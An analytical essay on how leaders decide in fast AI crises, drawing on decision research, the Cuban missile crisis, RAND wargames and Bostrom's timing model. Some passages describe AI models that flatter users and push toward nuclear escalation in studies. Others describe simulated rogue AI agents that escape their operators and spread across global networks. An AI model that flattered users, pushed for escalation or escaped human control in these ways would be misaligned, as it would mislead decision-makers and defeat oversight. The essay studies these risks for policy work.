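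Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, and researchers later worked out which signs they were using. Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. In either case, confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because wrong intuitions feel much the same as right ones.

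A single decision about AI usually combines several judgements, and some of them meet the conditions far better than others.

| Judgement | Are there regular cues? | Is there prompt feedback? | How far to trust a quick intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an odd pattern of requests is an attack | Often | Within hours or days | Quite far, from an experienced security engineer |
| How a familiar foreign counterpart will take a phone call | Sometimes | Within days | Somewhat, from someone who knows that person well |
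| Whether a new model has dangerous abilities that testers missed | They change with each generation | Slow and incomplete | Only as a reason to run more tests |
| Whether AI systems can safely build their successors for ten years | Nobody knows | None in time | Hardly at all |

The same person may be excellent at answering one kind of question and useless at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. An AI executive who has often been right about what the next model will be able to do has had plenty of feedback on that question. That feedback gives the executive no special insight into how China's leaders would respond to a pause, but success at predicting models may make the executive sound equally sure about both.

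Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He was giving them the disease himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients. A run of model releases without a disaster can also mislead a company. If each release had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten releases would still pass safely about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). The executives would conclude from experience that the warnings were exaggerated, and they could be badly wrong.

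### Whether experienced politicians do better

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested whether politicians are less prone to common errors of judgement than other people because they make decisions for a living. They gave the same tasks to sitting politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Just under 400 politicians completed the tasks on sunk costs and the status quo, and about 155 completed the one on framing.

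In psychology's classic framing task, people choose between a policy with a certain result and a gamble, with the same numbers described either as lives saved or as lives lost. The wording strongly affected how much risk the politicians would take. They were also more likely than citizens to stick with a policy presented as the existing one. In Canada, 76% of politicians chose the plan labelled as the status quo, against 60% of citizens. In Israel the figures were 68% and 64%, too close to show a difference.

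Politicians and citizens differed most clearly over sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. According to Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, politicians agreed to extend failing programmes far more often than citizens did, and larger losses did not make them less willing. This could matter if a government spends years and billions on an AI strategy and then learns that it was a mistake.

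These were hypothetical questions about policy, and most of the politicians were not national leaders. The study tested for bias, not the effects of haste, so it doesn't show that a deadline makes politicians' judgement worse. It does remove a common reason for relaxing safeguards, that people in high office can be relied on to correct for such errors themselves. Politicians may also sometimes stick with the status quo because voters punish leaders for changing course. That would explain their choices without making them any better for the public.

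### Groups under pressure

Leaders rarely decide alone. Their advisers can catch errors that one person would miss, but they can also make errors worse. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word groupthink for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. According to Janis's *Group think*, this starts when members try not to judge the ideas of their leader or colleagues too harshly. Even without threats, each adviser who has a doubt sees that everyone else seems content and keeps quiet.

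Time pressure gives doubters another reason to stay silent, because an objection takes up minutes that the group thinks it can't spare. It also gives the leader a respectable reason to cut a discussion short.

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined whether the way US presidents made decisions in 19 crises since the Second World War was linked to the outcomes. For each crisis, they counted how many of seven symptoms of a poor process were present, including surveying too few options, neglecting the risks of the preferred choice, searching poorly for information and failing to plan for setbacks. Outside experts rated each outcome for its effects on US interests and on international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

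A correlation across 19 cases can have other explanations. An easy crisis may allow both an orderly process and a good result. Historians who know that a decision failed may also describe the meetings behind it more harshly. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, and argued that new evidence showed the study's sources were incomplete. In Welch's view, this undermined both the study's conclusions and the criteria behind them. The original researchers published their own article on decision-making in the Cuban case in the same issue of the journal.

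*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) also supports the general link, using different cases. It examined 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, with outcomes rated by 21 foreign policy experts. The group's structure and its handling of information were both related to the outcomes, while features of the situation mattered very little. If that is right, leaders have a good deal of influence over how well their advisers perform, even in a crisis they did not choose. However, the study can't show that changing the process would have changed the outcome.

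More disagreement among advisers doesn't always improve decisions. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* describes groups whose members hold so many conflicting views that they stall or settle on an incoherent decision. An AI crisis could easily produce this, because it brings together intelligence officers, economists, engineers and company executives who may not agree on what the system can do. If such a group has an hour to decide, it may need more help reaching a decision than raising objections.

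### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He assembled a group of advisers who met in secret. On the first day they talked mostly about air strikes. Over the following days they split into smaller groups, wrote out the cases for a strike and for a naval blockade, and criticised each other's papers. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. On 22 October he announced a blockade. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately assured Khrushchev that American missiles would leave Turkey.

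Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took part in the discussions during the Cuban missile crisis. He later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. This is believable, since an air strike was the leading option on the first day. The Americans did not know that there were more than 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, several times their own estimate, or that those troops had battlefield nuclear weapons. An air strike followed by an invasion could therefore have started a nuclear war they did not expect.

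The extra days mainly allowed time to work out a second option properly. A blockade was slower than a strike, but it left both sides able to back down. Under the tenfold compression that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, the time between Kennedy's first briefing and his announcement of the blockade would shrink from more than six days to about 15 hours. Much of that would go on sleep and getting people to the meetings.

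We can't test Robert Kennedy's claim, and he had an interest in presenting the deliberations as wise. Welch's criticism is also a reason for caution, because it shows how much the accepted story of this crisis has depended on which documents were available. Time to think helped the president's advisers find a better plan, but each extra day of confrontation also increased the risk that an accident could have started the war. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and American ships harassed a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo.

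The secrecy that protected Kennedy's discussions would be harder to keep now. He had almost a week before the public knew there was a crisis. If a company's new model caused serious harm, users would probably post about it within minutes, and leaders would have to deliberate while the public demanded an answer.

### AI systems as crisis advisers

A language model can draft ten options and the objections to each within minutes. This could relieve the worst shortage in a fast crisis, the lack of time to develop an alternative to the first idea. But a tired group may accept the draft because it looks finished.

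Kahneman and Klein's review of earlier decision aids reports on 136 studies that compared statistical formulas with human judgement, mainly in medicine and psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, while people did better in only eight. The formulas did better largely because they used weak cues consistently, but they needed many similar past cases, a clear measure of success and conditions that stayed the same. An AI model that estimates how fast a software flaw will spread may have all of these, but one that recommends whether to threaten a rival over its AI programme has none of them, however fluent its reasoning. Modern language models can answer a much wider range of questions than those formulas, but this flexibility doesn't supply the missing record of outcomes.

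In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models 400 expert-written scenarios on subjects such as military escalation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Llama 3.1 model recommended escalation significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also often recommended milder action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. A government that changed supplier might therefore get more aggressive advice without knowing that the change was the cause.

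In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline, when holding back meant certain defeat.

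These were games between models, so the results do not show that human players would have been more careful in the same positions. The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Still, the effect of the deadline is a warning that a model that gave cautious advice in calm testing might advise very differently once officials tell it they have one hour left.

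Flattery by AI advisers is a subtler problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers as better. Personal conflicts are very different from disputes between nuclear powers, but the mechanism is close to the one Janis described, in which advisers avoid harsh judgements. An AI adviser is also available at any hour and sounds impartial.

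Relying too much on AI advice can do damage even if the advice is honest. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an automatic system is in charge, an effect known as automation bias. They also point out that weak but repetitive evidence tends to make people overconfident. If five officials ask the same model and get the same answer, they may feel that five advisers agree, although they have heard only one opinion.

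### What fits into an hour

Before anyone speaks, each adviser can spend five minutes writing down a preferred option and the main reason for it, while the leader withholds his or her own view. This preserves disagreements that would otherwise disappear after the first confident speech. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) builds on the 19 crises in the earlier study and lists five conditions linked to errors in handling information, including the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and the lack of methodical procedures. The evidence is a correlation from past crises, but the exercise takes so little time that it would be worth doing even if the effect were small.

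When an adviser is very sure of something, the leader can ask how many similar cases the adviser has handled, and how soon they found out whether they were right. These two questions take a minute and follow from Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The answers are more useful than a percentage from the adviser, because people without skill can be just as confident as people with it. They may also show that the leader needs a different expert.

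The group can then check every option against the one or two criteria that matter most, and carefully weigh only those that pass. Payne and colleagues simulated this combination, switching to full weighing once three or fewer options were left. With no time limit, it scored 0.66 to 0.84 with about two-thirds of the effort of weighing everything, and it did almost as well with a limit of 100 steps. With only 50 steps, it fell to between 0.27 and 0.48, and elimination alone did better. So a group with an hour has time to weigh the last three options, but a group with five minutes should keep eliminating.

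Rewording the choice takes a few more minutes. Someone can restate each option as both what it would save and what it would lose, remove the label "current policy", and ask whether the government would start the programme today if it had spent nothing so far. Sheffer and colleagues' results show why politicians need such prompts, though their experiment did not test whether the prompts work. Giving the job to an official who had no part in the original policy may help.

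Once the group favours a plan, it can run a premortem, a method Klein developed. Everyone imagines that the plan has gone ahead and ended in disaster, and spends two minutes writing down why. The facilitator then collects a reason from each person, starting with the leader. The leader can safely go first because the others have already written their answers, and hearing the leader criticise the plan makes it easier for them to do so too. The evidence for the method comes from research showing that people think of more reasons for an outcome when they are told it has definitely happened. More objections do not guarantee a better decision, and some will be far-fetched, so the group should ask which of the imagined failures it could prevent or detect early.

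Advisers should write down their own views before they consult an AI system, so that its answer doesn't become everyone's starting point. Whoever types the question should leave out what the leader prefers and ask for the strongest case for each of the remaining options. Asking again without the deadline would show whether the advice depends on it. If it does, a person needs to work out whether the deadline changes what is best or has only changed the model's tone. Someone should also check the two or three facts on which the recommendation rests against a source other than another copy of the same model. These precautions follow from what researchers know about flattery and automation bias, but researchers have tested them directly much less than the methods for human groups.

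The leader should say at the start who will decide and exactly when the discussion will end. Otherwise a group with many conflicting views can run out of time without choosing and be left with whatever happens by default. If harm is growing while people talk, the discussion should end well before the last possible moment, since the experiments in *When time is money* suggest that people who hold out for accuracy can lose more from the delay than they gain.

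## Finding the facts on which the choice turns

Once a group has agreed when it will decide, it has to choose what to find out before then. Officials in a crisis could ask for casualty figures, technical reports, market movements and the views of every ally, but most of the answers would not change their decision. They can use the time better by listing their options, asking which unknown fact would change how they rank them, and spending the remaining time on that fact alone.

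### How to pick the fact

A fact is pivotal if the best option depends on it. To test an unknown, the leader asks the advisers which option they would choose under each possible answer. If the answer wouldn't change their choice, they can drop the question, however interesting it is. The test takes a minute or two per question and doesn't require estimating probabilities. In the dispute over Fable 5, one pivotal fact was whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything that weaker public models could not.

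Probabilities help to show how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose that either China or a rogue AI (one that nobody controls) has carried out a cyberattack, and that p is the probability that it was China. If it was China, cooperating with its government would do 30 units more harm than confronting it. If it was a rogue AI, confronting China would do 90 units more harm than cooperating. Confronting China is then better only if:

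30p > 90(1 − p), which means p > 0.75

If a minister starts at 40%, an intelligence report that could raise the figure to 60% at most can't change this choice, because the threshold is 75%. Analysts should look for evidence that could raise the figure above 75%, or work on another question. The harm figures here are invented, but only their ratio affects the threshold, which is 75% for a ratio of three to one and 50% for equal harms. Advisers who can't put a number on either harm may still agree that one is about three times as bad as the other.

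### The "Day After AGI" exercises

The most relevant evidence about which facts leaders would look for comes from crisis simulations run by RAND, an American research organisation. Usually 10 to 16 people play for two hours without preparation. In most of the American scenarios, they act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, with a facilitator as national security adviser. The committee is the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in emergencies.

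Each exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss options their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president. In the second, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players respond again and reconsider their first decisions. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later identify the judgements the recommendations depended on.

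When the first report came out in October 2025, RAND team member Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to about 13 players per run. RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

### Robot Insurgency

The scenario called Robot Insurgency shows most clearly how one unknown can control a decision. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs held over two months from spring 2025, with these players:

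| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. All four groups discussed the likely culprit, and they favoured very different responses depending on who it was.

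| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI from spreading | Necessary partner |

The players thought the United States could not mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while also asking the Chinese government for close help with a rogue AI.

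China is a partner in two of the table's three rows, so analysts could start with a narrower question than "who did this?" and ask whether the Chinese government ordered the attack. They could leave the choice between terrorists and a rogue AI until later. Some evidence might arrive quickly, such as whether Chinese forces were moving or Chinese power stations were also failing. It would not be conclusive, because a Chinese cyberweapon that had escaped its makers could damage China too. Because such an escape is possible, finding out which country built the AI would not show whether its government intended the attack. The players wanted a way to tell accidents from deliberate attacks as well as to trace the owner.

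The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their motives. All four groups now considered cooperation with China vital and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such a case. A government that had spent the previous week mobilising against China would have had to ask China for help.

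Smith and colleagues list six other issues on which the players' advice depended, too many to investigate in an afternoon. One of the better candidates for a pivotal fact is whether the US government could carry out a wide shutdown of vulnerable machines. Players in all four runs doubted that it could, and officials could get at least a partial answer by phoning the companies that make and run the machines. Such calls are worth making early, because if an option turns out to be impossible, the group can drop every question that mattered only to that option.

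The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses. That is a reason to investigate the weakness the attackers had used, since the investigation would show which other systems they could reach. The rogue AI's motives also mattered in the second turn, when players considered counterattacks ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. But the AI did not communicate with them, so they would probably have learned very little about its motives from another hour of work.

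### Actions that suit every culprit

Some actions were worth taking whoever was to blame. The players called these no-regret options and named several:

- strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure
- doing the same for military assets, such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

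A leader can order such steps in the first few minutes, because they will be right whatever analysts find out about the attacker. They also make it safer to keep investigating, since each power station that engineers secure reduces the damage that could occur during another day of uncertainty.

"No-regret" has a looser meaning here than the formal measure of regret in decision theory. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that relies on it, and the disruption would be unnecessary if the attackers had never got in. Isolating the centre is therefore right whoever the attacker was, but still a gamble on whether the centre is infected. In two of the runs, players disagreed about whether the public should help by destroying suspect machines. Some compared this to civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

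A group can also spend its time on actions that nobody disputes and run out before it reaches the pivotal question about China. The leader could guard against this by having a deputy handle those actions while everyone else works on the China question.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario that involves no attack. US intelligence learns that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

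The players' recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also more seriously considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Tan's model of a race represents the same question as the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second.

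Nobody can work out in an hour how long such an advantage would last, but researchers can study the question beforehand. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself. If a government had already agreed on what would make a lead permanent, its advisers would only have to check whether those conditions were met.

Recommendations also depended on how much time the players thought was left to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Two advisers could agree on every fact about Chinese laboratories and still give the president different deadlines, because one was thinking of a machine that can do office work and the other of a machine that outperforms every scientist. It would help to ask instead about a particular ability, such as when a Chinese system will be able to break into power grids faster than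 engineers can repair the flaws. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence on that much more easily than on when China will reach AGI.

Some disagreements in Two Moonshots were only partly about facts. Players who worried most about threats to humanity would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Better evidence about whether people can control advanced AI might bring the two groups closer, but it would not settle how much danger is worth accepting for a lead. A leader can ask each adviser what finding would change their mind. If nobody can name one, more investigation won't help, and the leader will have to make the judgement.

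The same division limits what counts as a no-regret action. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations to help AI companies. These measures may seem safe to someone who fears only China, but reckless to someone who thinks faster progress is the main danger.

### When the fact is out of reach

Some pivotal facts are available in a crisis only if somebody prepared in advance to collect them. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants on a scenario called Viral Uplift. In it, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

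Here the players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular people and groups. Answering the first question would largely settle the second. If AI mainly helps a few hundred specialists who were already dangerous, agencies can try to watch them, but if it lets thousands of untrained people make a weapon, there are too many to watch, and restricting the models looks better. The players asked most urgently for better biological surveillance and early warning, which a government can't build in the middle of an outbreak.

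European officials faced a different difficulty in table-top exercises, because their best source of information had a stake in what they decided. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, and its only reliable way to assess the risks was through what the developer chose to share. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting a mistake, so ministers had a reason to believe reassuring reports.

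The officials also argued about whether the attacks were a national crisis when they could have been responding. In the second turn, somebody released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards. This made the risks of FlowGPT much less important to the decision, since attackers could now switch to a model the government could not withdraw. Analysts still working on the first question would have been wasting their time. A group should therefore repeat the test for pivotal facts whenever an option disappears.

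Players in two other scenarios never got the answer they needed. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Societal Warfare covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence quickly enough to use the answer.

*Cyber Surprise*, a scenario that RAND ran six times, shows how a group may behave when such a gap persists. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the exercises, in which a new Chinese AI system starts repairing the weaknesses that American agencies had been using to spy on Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone networks. The attacker could be the Chinese government, a Chinese AI that its operators no longer control, or someone else. Many players nonetheless argued for aggressive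 measures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it was lost.

They had reason to hurry, since the access was disappearing. But they were treating the most frightening answer as confirmed. If the AI had escaped its operators, sabotage might have harmed the people best placed to stop it. Before acting on an unconfirmed answer, a group can ask what its plan would do if each of the other answers were true.

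An adversary may also falsify the information that decision-makers are waiting for. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a simulated conflict in which an AI agent playing China first disrupted logistics contractors, then corrupted the data that American planners used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. The more a decision depends on one fact, the more it is worth getting that fact from two sources that an attacker could not compromise in the same way.

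### How far to trust the exercises

The players in these exercises were not a representative sample. For Robot Insurgency, RAND began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from national security agencies, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by invitees or RAND's experts. Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in the US government as principals or staff, and 11 of them were in the fourth run. The third run consisted mostly of junior analysts. Its players may have been as clever as a real cabinet, but they had less experience of how presidents and foreign governments behave.

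The scenarios also shaped the results. RAND's designers left the attacker unknown in the first turn of Robot Insurgency and asked the players to consider who it was, so it is unsurprising that attribution came up in every run. The finding that the preferred responses excluded one another is more informative, but it too depends on a script in which China, terrorists and a rogue AI were all believable suspects. The staffs' prepared courses of action also gave the players a starting list of options, so we can learn little from the exercises about how well leaders would come up with their own.

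Light role-play leaves out much of what makes real decisions hard, because no player stands to lose an election or a relative. A player who recommends confronting China for the sake of discussion might hesitate if the order were real, or might be more aggressive after seeing the bodies in Los Angeles. RAND also had no measure of whether a choice was right. The second turn revealed the culprit, but its events were scripted rather than derived from the players' recommendations.

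Repeated runs do help answer the more modest question of what people in this position will ask for. If only half of all comparable groups would raise some issue, the chance that four independent groups all raise it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. So if an issue came up in all four runs, most such groups would probably raise it in this scenario. The calculation overstates the evidence somewhat, because the groups came from overlapping professional circles and the script prompted some of the questions.

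A request is more impressive when it comes from players in different scenarios and countries. Players facing a rogue AI, a Chinese crash programme and a misused European model all wanted their governments to be able to assess AI systems for themselves. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts, which draws on 26 games with government, business and civil-society players, recommends the same thing. A government could act on that request without knowing which of the crises, if any, will happen.

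The number of reports makes this agreement look stronger than it is. RAND's economic report and *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control each cover 26 games, but both include games of the Business and Civil Society scenario from overlapping dates, so some of the same discussions may appear in both. For the economic report, researchers used an internal AI tool to combine the findings and then reviewed them, a process that could have hidden disagreements among the players.

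Larger and more controlled games could test whether knowing a fact changes decisions. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, describe wargames they design as experiments, with enough plays for statistical analysis. Smith and colleagues are considering letting players identify the attacker quickly in future runs of Robot Insurgency. RAND could give that ability to half the groups at random and see whether those groups chose differently from the others, and whether they were less inclined to prepare for war with China before learning that China was not to blame.

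## Deciding now or waiting for better evidence

Sometimes a pivotal fact won't be available until next month or next year, and a leader has to either act on weak evidence or wait while the danger may be growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment written for policymakers, calls this choice the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

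The choice between acting now and waiting is harder for some risks than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust evidence about harms from AI-generated media and about weaknesses in computer security, but it has to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that may come with future abilities. A regulator therefore has little basis for citing thin evidence as a reason not to act on faked videos, but could reasonably cite it for AI systems that escape human control. The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, so even its newest findings were a year old by the end of 2026.

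Whether to wait depends on what the leader would learn in the meantime, what would be lost by delaying, and which mistakes someone could undo later.

### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why irreversible mistakes deserve special treatment. They considered whether to develop a wild area that nobody could restore afterwards. If people expect to learn more about the area's value, a positive average return is not enough to justify building now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because building now gives up the chance to use what they learn. The value of keeping that chance is called option value.

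Suppose a company asks a government for permission to publish a new model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone could then copy them, so publication could not be undone. There is a 60% chance that publication is safe and brings 10 units of benefit a year for two years. There is a 40% chance that it is dangerous and does 12 units of harm a year. Tests will show which is true by the end of the first year.

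| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | 2 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12) | 2.4 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, publish anyway | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
| Wait a year, publish only if the tests show it is safe | 0.6 × 10 | 6.0 |

Waiting for the tests is worth 6.0, compared with 2.4 for publishing now and 0 for never publishing. A minister who considered only the last two options would publish now. Waiting without learning anything would be worth 1.2, so the option value is 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8. This equals the expected harm in the second year that the tests allow the government to avoid.

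Waiting can be worthwhile even if the tests might not settle the question. If they have a chance c of settling it and otherwise provide no information, waiting is worth 1.2 + 4.8c, so it is better than publishing now if c is above 25%. Below that, the government would be giving up a year of likely benefits for evidence it probably won't get.

If the company instead keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers, releasing now becomes better than waiting, even though the uncertainty is the same, because the company can later withdraw the model. Releasing now yields 1.2 in the first year and 6.0 in the second, for a total of 7.2.

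Option value can also favour acting early. If a dangerous model will have spread to thousands of private computers by next year, a restriction could work only if it is imposed this year. A government that restricts the model now can still lift the restriction later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that early measures can become entrenched. An expiry date would reduce that risk, provided that legislators let the rule lapse.

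### The go/no-go sum

If the technology could save lives, waiting may also mean that more people die before it arrives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an illness that will be fatal without it.

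His first calculation allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

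(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom regards 1,400 years as conservative but told one reader that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily. He also told a critic that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis, because the calculation leaves out too much. It values a gamble between 1,400 years and immediate death by the average number of years, which few people would do with their own lives. It also excludes the most obvious alternative, launching later when the risk is lower.

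### When to stop waiting

Bostrom next assumes that safety research steadily reduces the risk that a launch would kill everyone. This risk is currently p and falls at rate k. The yearly death rate is m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one, so each person lives another 1/m1 years on average after a successful launch.

We can find the stopping point by asking what a little more waiting does to life expectancy, counted in years of life per year of delay:

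- Safety work reduces the risk by kp, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth 1/m1 years, so the gain is kp/m1.
- People live through the delay itself, which adds 1.
- People die during the delay at the rate m0, and each of them misses a launch worth (1 − p)/m1 years, so the loss is m0(1 − p)/m1.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains are larger than the loss:

kp/m1 + 1 > m0(1 − p)/m1

Multiplying by m1 gives kp + m1 > m0 − m0p, and collecting the terms in p gives:

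p > (m0 − m1) / (k + m0)

People should wait until the risk falls to the stopping level, p\*, and then launch. If the risk starts at p0, the wait is ln(p0/p\*)/k years.

With Bostrom's figures, m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400, so the numerator is about 0.0243. The value of k is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, for a yearly fall of 10%, and 0.693 for a yearly halving. The table starts from a risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from the formula | Wait in Bostrom's published table |
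|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | Launch at once |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | Not listed |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months | 11.9 months |

The formula also reproduces his waiting times for other starting risks, with one exception. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the published table gives 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%. The correct figure is 31.4 years, as a reader who reprogrammed the model pointed out below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

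In the 10% case, launching at once gives an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years raises that to about 910, although about a fifth of the people alive today die before the launch. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year of delay would add about 27.5 years through greater safety and one through ordinary living, but subtract about 28.5 through deaths, so waiting longer would no longer raise the average.

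If safety improves very slowly, waiting isn't worth it. When the risk falls by 1% a year, the first year of delay reduces it from 50% to 49.5%, which adds about 7 years of life on average. But that year also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that would add 700 years on average, a loss of about 17 years. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is well worth it, but the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. From a starting risk of 50%, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8% a year. If the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, in the model, it is best to launch immediately.

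### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

The recommendation to launch at once when safety progress is slow is the most startling result, and it is also the least stable. Bostrom reruns the model with several changes, adding each to the ones before. He discounts future years by 3% a year, then makes life after the launch twice as good as life now, then assumes that people value an extra decade less if they already expect centuries. These are the waits from a starting risk of 50%:

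| Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And an aversion to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

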